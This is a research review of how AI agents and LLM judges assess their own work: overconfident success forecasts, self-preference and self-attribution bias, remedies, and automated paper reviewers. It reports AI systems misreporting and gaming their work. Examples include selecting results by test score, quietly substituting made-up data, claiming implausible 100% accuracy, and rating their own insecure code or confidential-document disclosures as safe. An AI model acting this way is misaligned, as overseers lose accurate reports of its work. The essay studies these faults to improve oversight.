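Agents do much worse when they estimate whether work has succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software repairs. One session of a model wrote the repair, and another session of the same model estimated the probability that it would pass the hidden tests. For finished repairs, GPT's estimates averaged 73%, while its actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude.

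Seeing the finished work did not help the models pick out the failures. Given one successful repair and one failed one, GPT would rate the successful one higher 58% of the time after reading both, and 62% of the time after seeing only the tasks. The other two models showed the same pattern. The differences are within the margin of error, but a reviewer who has seen the work should do clearly better than one who hasn't. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

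Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut GPT's average overestimate from 39 to 26 points and Claude's from 34 to 20. Even so, always predicting each model's overall success rate would have earned a better Brier score than any method in the main comparison. For GPT, this would have scored 0.23, against 0.31 for the bug-hunting reviewer and 0.40 for the ordinary one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident. In one experiment, they offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that it could complete about half. The model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but was no better at telling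 which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as it had at first. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

The forecasts in rTaste look much better than this, perhaps because Kanke's models are newer. The questions also differ, since the rTaste agents predicted whether a measured effect would pass a threshold they had chosen themselves, while a coding agent has to predict whether its work contains a mistake it hasn't noticed. Two of the six rTaste agents underestimated their chances. Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline for their coding tasks either, so nobody knows how much better a programmer would do.

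The coding results are more worrying for self-grading, because deciding whether a finished experiment supports a claim is more like reviewing a code repair than forecasting an effect.

### Predictions in The Little Scientist

An agent that runs many experiments in a row might learn to predict its own results. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents repeatedly improve a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing each new version, an agent had to predict a range for that version's score. Smith then removed parts of this procedure one at a time to see which mattered, running each variant ten times.

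In the five variants that kept the prediction step, the actual score fell inside the predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time. Most misses were below the range, except in one variant where they were split evenly above and below it. Accuracy did not improve during a run, even though all but one variant required the agent to compare each prediction with its result before making the next. The variant without that comparison had the 32% rate, and the others ranged from 49% to 61%, so the comparison may have helped a little, though Smith did not test this.

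The agents had to give a low and a high score, but the prompt didn't specify how often the result should fall between them. A hit rate of 50% would be fine if the agents had meant the range to contain half of the results. The stronger evidence of optimism is that the misses were mostly on one side. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) did specify a level, and in its tests on 24 prediction tasks, ranges that should have contained 80% of the outcomes contained about half.

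Agents that made no predictions did no worse than agents that followed the full procedure. After fifteen attempts, their programs averaged 0.843 on the benchmark, compared with 0.794 for the full procedure. With ten runs per variant, the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, so it can't show whether the predictions did harm or had a small benefit. The results do suggest that predictions didn't help the agent much. A registered prediction can still help an outsider check whether the agent later changed its account.

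Smith's conclusion that agents cannot predict outcomes accurately even with the necessary information is too broad, because it rests on one task and one model, GLM-4.7. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the later GLM-5.3 was among the weakest forecasters, and its forecasts explained less than half as much of the variation as those of the best Claude model. Some models also became less overconfident with experience in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment.

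Smith also argues that rewarding agents for accurate predictions would probably not help, because it would create "a second optimized proxy", another score that may not reflect the quality of the program. The concern is reasonable, since late in some runs the programs with the highest benchmark scores did badly on held-out data. But no variant rewarded accurate predictions, so the claim is untested.

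An agent that writes the program whose score it predicts could leave the program unchanged, predict the current score and be right every time. An agent that forecasts somebody else's experiment can't do this. If it also has no influence over the question or how the result is judged, a proper scoring rule gives it a reason to be honest. A laboratory can then use its forecasts to choose experiments, even if forecasting never improves any program.

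Outside evaluation can partly correct the predictions, though Smith doubted it would. Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT's estimates with a simple formula based on actual outcomes, which reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. The formula left the order of the estimates unchanged, so GPT was no better at telling good repairs from bad ones. Feedback on outcomes can correct overconfidence with a simple adjustment, but a forecaster needs better information or better judgment to know which experiments will work.

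### Whether agents know something an outsider doesn't

One could argue for letting an agent grade itself if it knew things about its experiment that it could not pass on. The rTaste comparison found no clear sign of such knowledge, and other experiments had similar results.

Ning and colleagues tested whether an agent's explanation of a planned change helps a model forecast the effect of that change. On 72 cases from a collection of toxicity data, the average error was 0.0206 without the explanation and 0.0204 with it. Repeated forecasts agreed with each other much more closely when the model had the explanation, which a reader could easily have mistaken for accuracy. With a second forecasting model, adding the explanation raised the error from 0.0182 to 0.0202. The error fell when the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct, so the method could detect a good explanation.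 They could not confirm that agents' explanations improve accuracy, though they did not prove that the explanations are useless.

Research on simpler questions suggests that a model's internal activity contains a little information about whether its answers are correct that another model's activity doesn't. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's correctness from either its own internal activity or another model's. Both sources usually worked about equally well. The model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but none in mathematical reasoning. Predicting an experiment seems closer to reasoning than to recalling a fact. The models tested were mostly small and open, and the classifiers used signals that the models might never express in a stated probability.

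*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar test with larger models. After training, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. As in rTaste, a stronger outside model was more useful than the model that had done the work. When neither model could see the answers, they did about equally well.

Agents can also fail to use the knowledge they have. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for games and other tasks, along with checks meant to report failures. When the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five domains. When OpenAI's Codex, the strongest agent, was told that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, its new programs for one game missed 6% of failures, down from 69%. Three open models still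 missed most failures.

None of these studies tests the private knowledge that matters most for a verdict. An agent that runs its own experiment knows which runs it discarded, which settings it tried first and which odd results it ignored. The agents in rTaste ran no experiments, so they had no such history. An agent with a stake in the result has most reason to leave this history out, but others can recover much of it from the executor's logs. An agent with useful private knowledge should therefore contribute a forecast and hand over its logs, but it doesn't need to decide whether it was right.

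## Whether language models favour their own work when they judge it

Developers often use language models to judge model output, and sometimes a model judges its own. Researchers have looked for self-preference bias, where a model favours its own output over other models', and self-attribution bias, which concerns how it judges a single output. Better measurements have considerably reduced estimates of self-preference bias. Self-attribution bias is probably the bigger concern for a research agent that judges a result in the same conversation in which it produced it.

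### Why a high mark for its own work proves little

Suppose a model compares 100 of its answers with another model's and picks its own 70 times. It may be biased, or its answers may be better. To tell which, someone has to estimate how many of its 100 answers were actually better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimate this with a "gold judgement", the majority verdict of three other models. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

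DBG = share of comparisons the model awards itself − share the gold judgement awards it.

If the model wins 65 of the 100 comparisons under the gold judgement, its DBG score is 5 percentage points. If it wins 75, the score is −5, and the model is underrating itself even though it picked its own answer 70 times.

Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's slightly less often than the gold judgement did. It awarded itself 52.3% of the comparisons and the gold judgement gave it 54.5%, for a DBG score of −2.2. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would suggest a slight bias towards itself, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same answers.

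The gold judgement is only an estimate. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of the 100 pairs of answers checked. It also reflects any preference that all three models share, so a DBG score a few points from zero is weak evidence of bias in either direction.

A model can get a large DBG score because it is bad at judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against the same Llama opponent, while the 14B version scored 2.1. If a model deserves to win 8% of its comparisons but picks at random, it will award itself about 50%, and its DBG score will be about 42 without any favouritism. Qwen2.5-0.5B may well be in this position, since its opponent is 140 times its size.

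### When a model is right to prefer itself

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers, so they did not need a gold judgement of which answer was better. Eleven models compared their own answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with those of the same seven opponents. Models that were better at a task also tended to judge it better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

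The strongest models' preference for their own answers was usually justified. When only one of two mathematics solutions was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model's own solution is rarely wrong. Suppose it is correct in 960 of 1,000 comparisons where exactly one solution is correct. If the model chooses its own solution in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, then 960 of its 994 votes for itself (96.6%) are right.

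This barely distorts a ranking of models, but it is a serious fault in a judge that is supposed to catch mistakes. In the example, the judge catches at most six of its 40 errors, and a research agent that checks its own result needs to be good at judging those 40 cases.

The 86% does not all come from favouritism, though. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may struggle to judge anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge gives the replacement just as much support against the better answer, authorship has made no difference.

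Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, though models differed widely. In the table, the first column of figures shows the average probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer, and the last shows how far that exceeded its support for another model's wrong answer. The middle column shows its support for the other model's answer, calculated by subtracting the last column from the first.

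| Judge and task | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

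Several larger models kept a clear preference for their own mistakes, while many small ones had no preference or the opposite one. Some samples were small (Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 mathematics problems wrong). The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, so agreement with the answer can't easily explain the remaining preference.

The control in effect tests why the judge errs, but a laboratory also cares about the error itself. Llama-3.3-70B gave a 42% probability to wrong answers it had not written. Hiding the author would not reduce that part of the error, though using a more capable judge might.

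### Familiarity, recognition and agreement

Early work on the causes focused on GPT-4. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first posted in 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs of chatbot replies. When people preferred GPT-4's own reply, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the other reply, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42.5%). This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

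This probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, so the pairs it lost were probably closer on average, and even an impartial judge would make more mistakes on close pairs.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that models favour familiar text, and measured familiarity by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. If the probabilities for a text of *N* tokens are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

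exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*N*).

The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of 1/20. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Text usually has low perplexity for the model that wrote it.

Most of the judges the researchers tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and about equally whether the judge or another model had written them. If this explanation is right, a model overrates its own text because the text is predictable, and it doesn't need to identify the author to do so. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, so they did not test the explanation on it.

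The rival explanation is that models favour their own work because they recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed this in 2024, and Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested it on reading-comprehension questions in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models judged pairs of answers, each with an explanation, and in a separate session tried to identify which answer they had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, recognising its own answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63.

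Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges recognised their answers less often and were less likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. The same edits had much less effect when a model judged two answers by other models, so they had not simply made the answers worse.

In the next experiment, each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Mahbub and Feng expected this to remove the remaining clues to authorship, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with.

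Agreement could also explain part of the original correlation. A model that must identify which of two conflicting answers it wrote could sensibly guess the one it judges correct. Its "recognition" and its preference would then reflect the same judgement about the question.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity. This does not support the explanation that models prefer their own output because it is familiar to them, meaning that it has low perplexity.

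*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment that removed differences in writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored the selections, including their own, without knowing whose they were. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. But after adjusting for the quality of the selections and how harshly each model judged, models scored their own only 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale.

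That estimate leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges the difference was 0.18, but the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let it vary by judge. Individual judges differed a good deal. The result is hard to reconcile with the familiarity account, because a model's own habitual choices should be familiar to it. It also fits the agreement account poorly, although a choice of story elements has no correct answer for a judge to get wrong.

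### Pass-or-fail verdicts in 2026

Some models favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models', and three showed no clear tendency.

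LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given one in both orders only 43% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. Because a model can favour or undervalue its own work, a laboratory has to measure this bias in the particular judge it plans to use. A judge that undervalues its own work will record some true successes as failures.

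A research verdict is usually a yes or no on one criterion, and Pombal and colleagues came closest to testing whether models favour their own work in such verdicts. In one of their experiments, models read programs and decided whether each would pass a particular test. The researchers had run the tests, so they knew the correct answers. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failing programs by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

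For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 25. It was 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Qwen3-235B showed no bias towards itself. A judge with a ratio of 20 might, for example, wrongly pass 2% of other models' failures and 40% of its own. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the experiment, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the bias.

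GPT-5 tended to fail on harder problems, which explains part of the ratio. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all twelve judges found them, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. On a second benchmark, which tested following instructions such as "no commas", its ratio was only 1.5, and the interval was consistent with no bias.

The programming result may come from a repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it will probably misread the problem again when it predicts whether the program passes. Grouping by the average difficulty for twelve judges wouldn't remove a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5. A research agent could similarly misunderstand a metric when it writes the evaluation code and again when it reads the result, even if it no longer knew that it had written the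 code.

A model's bias towards its own work is harder to detect when the criteria are subjective than when running tests can settle whether the work is correct. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, measured against a vote among five other models. A bonus of that size could easily change the order of two closely matched systems.

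### The same code in a different part of the conversation

Self-attribution experiments avoid comparing outputs of different quality by keeping the output the same. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on programming and on using email and other tools.

A turn is a single message from the user or the model. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote code and rated it in one reply. In the previous-turn condition, the user asked the model to rate code that appeared as its earlier reply in the conversation. In the new-context condition, the user presented the code in a new conversation, usually without naming an author.

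In the main experiment, models fixed bugs in real software projects and rated the correctness of each fix. The projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues summarised the ratings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

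GPT-5's ratings of its own repairs had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. This means GPT-5 ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a new context, but about 8 in 100 and 11 in 100, respectively, in the two conditions where the conversation presented the repair as its own.

The ratings rose most for repairs that did not work, perhaps partly because working repairs already had high ratings and little room to rise. Inflating mainly the ratings of failed repairs makes a judge worse at identifying them. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the repairs would have stayed in the same order and a higher threshold would have corrected the inflation.

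When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. The code's position in the conversation mattered mainly when the model had actually written the code. Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples from other sources, which would not have revealed this problem.

In another test, the models had written insecure code after following malicious instructions hidden in a project. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such code when it was presented as the judge's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated its disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the disclosure in a new context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own earlier action. Shifts that large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

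Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The experiments were short, with one action and one rating. A research agent may spend hours on an experiment before judging it, and Khullar and colleagues did not test whether the bias grows or fades over that time.

Judging in a new context also doesn't ensure accuracy. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also worked in separate sessions, but GPT-5.2 Codex had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.99 for the earlier GPT-5 in Khullar's study. The two studies differed in their tasks and their selection of repairs, and the gap is a reason not to expect 0.99 elsewhere.

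### Telling a model whose work it is

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate the risk of an insecure piece of code in a new context. They told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or did not mention an author. The average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The researchers concluded that stating authorship has little effect by itself.

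Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. After their blind test, they paired selections of story elements that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection twice, once with the label "your own selection" and once with the label "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the "other" label. The selection's true source made no measurable difference.

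Compared with their blind scores, six of the ten judges scored selections labelled "own" higher and those labelled "other" lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Half a point on Khullar's scale is 5% of the range, and 0.43 points on Chae's scale of 1 to 7 is about 7%. Khullar and colleagues call their effect small because they compare it with the much larger effect of the conversation itself, whereas Chae and colleagues compare theirs with zero.

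The rest of the difference between the studies' results may come from their tasks. A competent judge can check whether code has a security hole, but the originality of a set of story elements is a matter of taste, so a hint about the author is more likely to sway the judge there. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with checkable answers. The studies also used different models, and Chae's were newer.

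Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after a separate model had made their style more uniform. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, with similar gains for novelty and excitement, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These shifts are small and would rarely change an agent's choice between two proposals of clearly different quality, but they could change its choice between two of similar quality.

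Neither study tested whether a false label can cancel the effect of the conversation, for example by telling a model that somebody else wrote the code in its own previous turn.

### How well the remedies work

Moving the work to a new context is the simplest remedy for self-attribution and the one with the best evidence. It takes more computation, because a follow-up question in the old conversation can reuse what the model has already computed. The new session should receive the registration and the raw logs, because a verdict based only on the agent's summary of an experiment can't account for anything the summary omits.

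Leaving out the author's name is easy and avoids the effect that Chae and colleagues measured. A model's preference for its own output over a different one is harder to remove, because the model can still recognise its own style and agree with its own opinions.

Changing the style of the answers reduces the bias somewhat. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same attractive or humorous style, and the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mahbub and Feng found that paraphrasing made the bias worse, but in their set-up the judge itself rewrote its competitor's answer, instead of an outside model rewriting both. Their answers also contradicted each other on a question of fact, which a change of style cannot hide.

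Rewriting research results to disguise which model wrote them can change their meaning. A model that improves the prose may also turn "no significant difference" into "a similar result". If the judge can work directly from the numbers, there is little prose to rewrite.

Asking the judge to reason first has given mixed results. In their study of checkable answers, Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned in writing first, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found that reasoning reduced the excess in some cases but increased it in others, especially for Qwen models. Given these results and Khullar's on reasoning budgets, asking for reasoning is a reasonable precaution against ordinary mistakes but can't be relied on to reduce bias.

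Breaking the judgement into parts seems more promising. Yang and colleagues made judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias of strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. A research judge could similarly rule separately on whether the code followed the registration, whether any exclusion was justified and whether the number passed the threshold.

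Statistical correction adjusts a judge's scores without changing the judge. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players from their wins and losses. A small neural network moved each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own model ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

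Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Because it corrects a ranking, it also needs many comparisons and can't correct a single verdict.

A much simpler correction works for an agent's overall success rate. Suppose the judge passes every true success and also passes a fraction *f* of the failures. If it records a success rate *h*, the true rate is

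(*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

The agent that recorded half of its misses as hits had a recorded hit rate of 80%. The formula gives the true rate, (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, but doesn't show which 20 hits were false. Someone also has to measure *f* by rechecking a sample of the agent's own work that was judged in the same kind of conversation. An estimate of *f* from other models' work could be far too low, as it would have been for GPT-5.

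### Verdicts on an agent's own forecast

The models in all these experiments judged answers, programs, actions or proposals. No model had to decide whether an event had occurred after giving that event a probability. The rTaste study had suitable forecasts, but a rerun determined whether the events had occurred, so the study doesn't show how the agents would have judged the outcomes themselves.

Studies of self-preference and self-attribution measure something like an agent's bias towards its own idea, but they would not measure its interest in defending a forecast. An agent might also stay close to its stated probability just because that number appears earlier in the conversation.

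To separate these effects, researchers could give a model the logs and registrations of finished experiments whose outcomes an outsider had already settled. They would keep these materials the same and vary whether the model had proposed the idea, whether the conversation continued or started afresh, and whether the earlier forecast was 10% or 80%. More "occurred" verdicts after the 80% forecast would show a bias towards the model's prediction, while more for its own ideas, whatever the forecast, would show a bias towards the idea. With about 390 verdicts in each condition, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, so a collection the size of rTaste's would be about large enough.

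The choice of experiments would matter more than their number. Few models will misread a gain of 5 points as a failure to reach 2, so the test would need cases that call for judgement, like the unstable fourth training run.

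## When a system reviews its own research papers

Judging a written claim is harder than checking whether a gain reached 2 percentage points, which takes only arithmetic once the runs are finished. If the agent in the training example writes that ordering problems by difficulty improves mathematical reasoning, a reviewer must decide whether the baseline was fair and whether one small model and one test set can support such a broad claim. Several AI scientist systems give this job to a language model, and some have it review papers that the system itself wrote.

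### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist, developed at the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, proposes machine learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the Automated Reviewer that grades its papers.

The reviewer works from the finished manuscript, without the code or experiment logs. A program extracts the text from the PDF, and OpenAI's o4-mini model reads it alongside the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model scores the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and decides whether to accept or reject it.

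The system repeats this five times with the same prompt, so the reviews differ only by chance. The same model then acts as area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews at a conference, and merges the five into a final review and decision. Of the additions Yamada and colleagues tested, only this one consistently improved every measure of accuracy.

The Automated Reviewer's final decision comes too late to affect the research. Other models choose which experiments to extend while the research is running, and people picked the papers that went to outside reviewers. Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer mainly to compare versions of the system. Its scores are their evidence that the papers improve with newer language models and more computing power. But the scores could show the same trend if newer models simply write more convincing papers, because the reviewer reads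 only the text.

### Its accuracy on human papers

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training, and a separate set from 2025, after the model's training data ended. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees judged the same submissions. They scored one committee's decisions by treating the other's as the correct answers.

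Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

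Accuracy dropped only slightly after the cutoff, so memorised decisions probably helped little, if at all. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy supports this, but the human and automated figures come from different conferences.

The two made very different errors, however. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Mistaken rejections may matter more to a conference with limited space, since good papers lose their place. When a system reviews its own work, the greater concern should be mistaken acceptances, because each one lets a weak claim through.

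Changing the prompt might fix much of this. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues told the reviewer to reject when uncertain. It then accepted 18% of rejected papers instead of 45%, and turned down 41% of accepted papers instead of 15%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so they kept the original prompt. The stricter prompt looks like the better choice for screening a system's own papers.

### Why this doesn't establish its accuracy on the system's own papers

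One reason is the base rate. If 30 of 100 human papers deserve acceptance, the reviewer, with its 2025 error rates, accepts 25 of those and 36 of the others, so about 41% of its acceptances are right. If only 5 of 100 papers from an AI system deserve acceptance, the reviewer, with the same error rates, accepts 4 of those and 49 of the others, so only 8% of its acceptances are right.

The error rates may well change too. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among the system's common failures. Good prose from a human author is a useful sign of good work, because someone who writes carefully has probably taken some care with the experiment. It is a much weaker sign from a language model, which can write fluently about an experiment even when the code does something other than what the paper describes. The reviewer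 may also favour text written by a similar model, a tendency known as self-preference bias.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that model reviewers scored model-written papers above matched human ones. In the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human annotators chose the human paper 57% of the time and the model's paper 33% of the time. Because the researchers picked the most extreme pairs, this result shows that the reviewers can be badly wrong, but not how often.

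The direct evidence on The AI Scientist's own papers comes from three manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues selected them by hand and submitted them to an ICLR workshop, where human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer judged all three to be below the standard for a main conference, as did the researchers on the team. With a prompt adjusted for workshops, it passed only the paper the workshop would have accepted. This is encouraging, but choosing one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the same paper.

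### Choosing results after seeing the test scores

A paper can also mislead because of how its method was chosen, even if every number it reports is accurate. Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between methods, and a test set for one final measurement. If they choose the method by its test score, that score is too high. Suppose five training recipes all have a true accuracy of 61% on problems like those in a 1,000-problem test. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 62.8% on average, nearly 2 points too high through luck alone.

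Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two AI scientist systems do this: Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which starts without a code template. The systems had to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The task was invented, so they could not have seen it in training.

The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects, all ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The system's selection step chose from each version of each set ten times, for 200 choices per version. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions.

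Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time in the original sets and 43.5% in the reversed ones. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original sets, but chose that candidate 49% of the time when its test score was the best.

A model that sees a high test score and a low validation score may reasonably take the test score as the better guide to quality. The fault is in the design, which shows test scores to the selector. Developers could hide them until the choice is final. Luo and colleagues measured how systems select, but they did not estimate how much selecting on test scores inflates the results in ordinary papers.

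Tests for three other faults gave less alarming results. Neither system trained on test data, and neither seemed to pick metrics to make its results look better. The order in which the prompt listed the metrics did affect the choice, however. When choosing benchmarks, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of cases. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest group when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it could not.

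Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset of it or with data they had made up, and their papers did not always mention this. In two runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% test accuracy on a task where the researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% of the examples, so a valid method could be expected to score at most about 80%. Readers of the paper would not know about the mislabelling and would see only an excellent result.

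### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half of which contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They told the model which fault to look for and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with logs and code too |
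|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of a metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless, which is a serious problem for The AI Scientist's reviewer, which reads nothing else. Yamada and colleagues gave it only the paper to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair, and they suggest adding logs in future. Few outsiders could do the same check for most systems, because most of those that Ding and colleagues surveyed release neither seeds nor execution traces.

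Access to logs and code doesn't make the check reliable either. The model caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the clean cases. If 10 of 100 papers had a given fault, it would flag about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so a person would have to check every flagged paper. Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match, and faults that arise naturally may be harder to find. The model was a small one from 2025, though, and a current model would probably do better.

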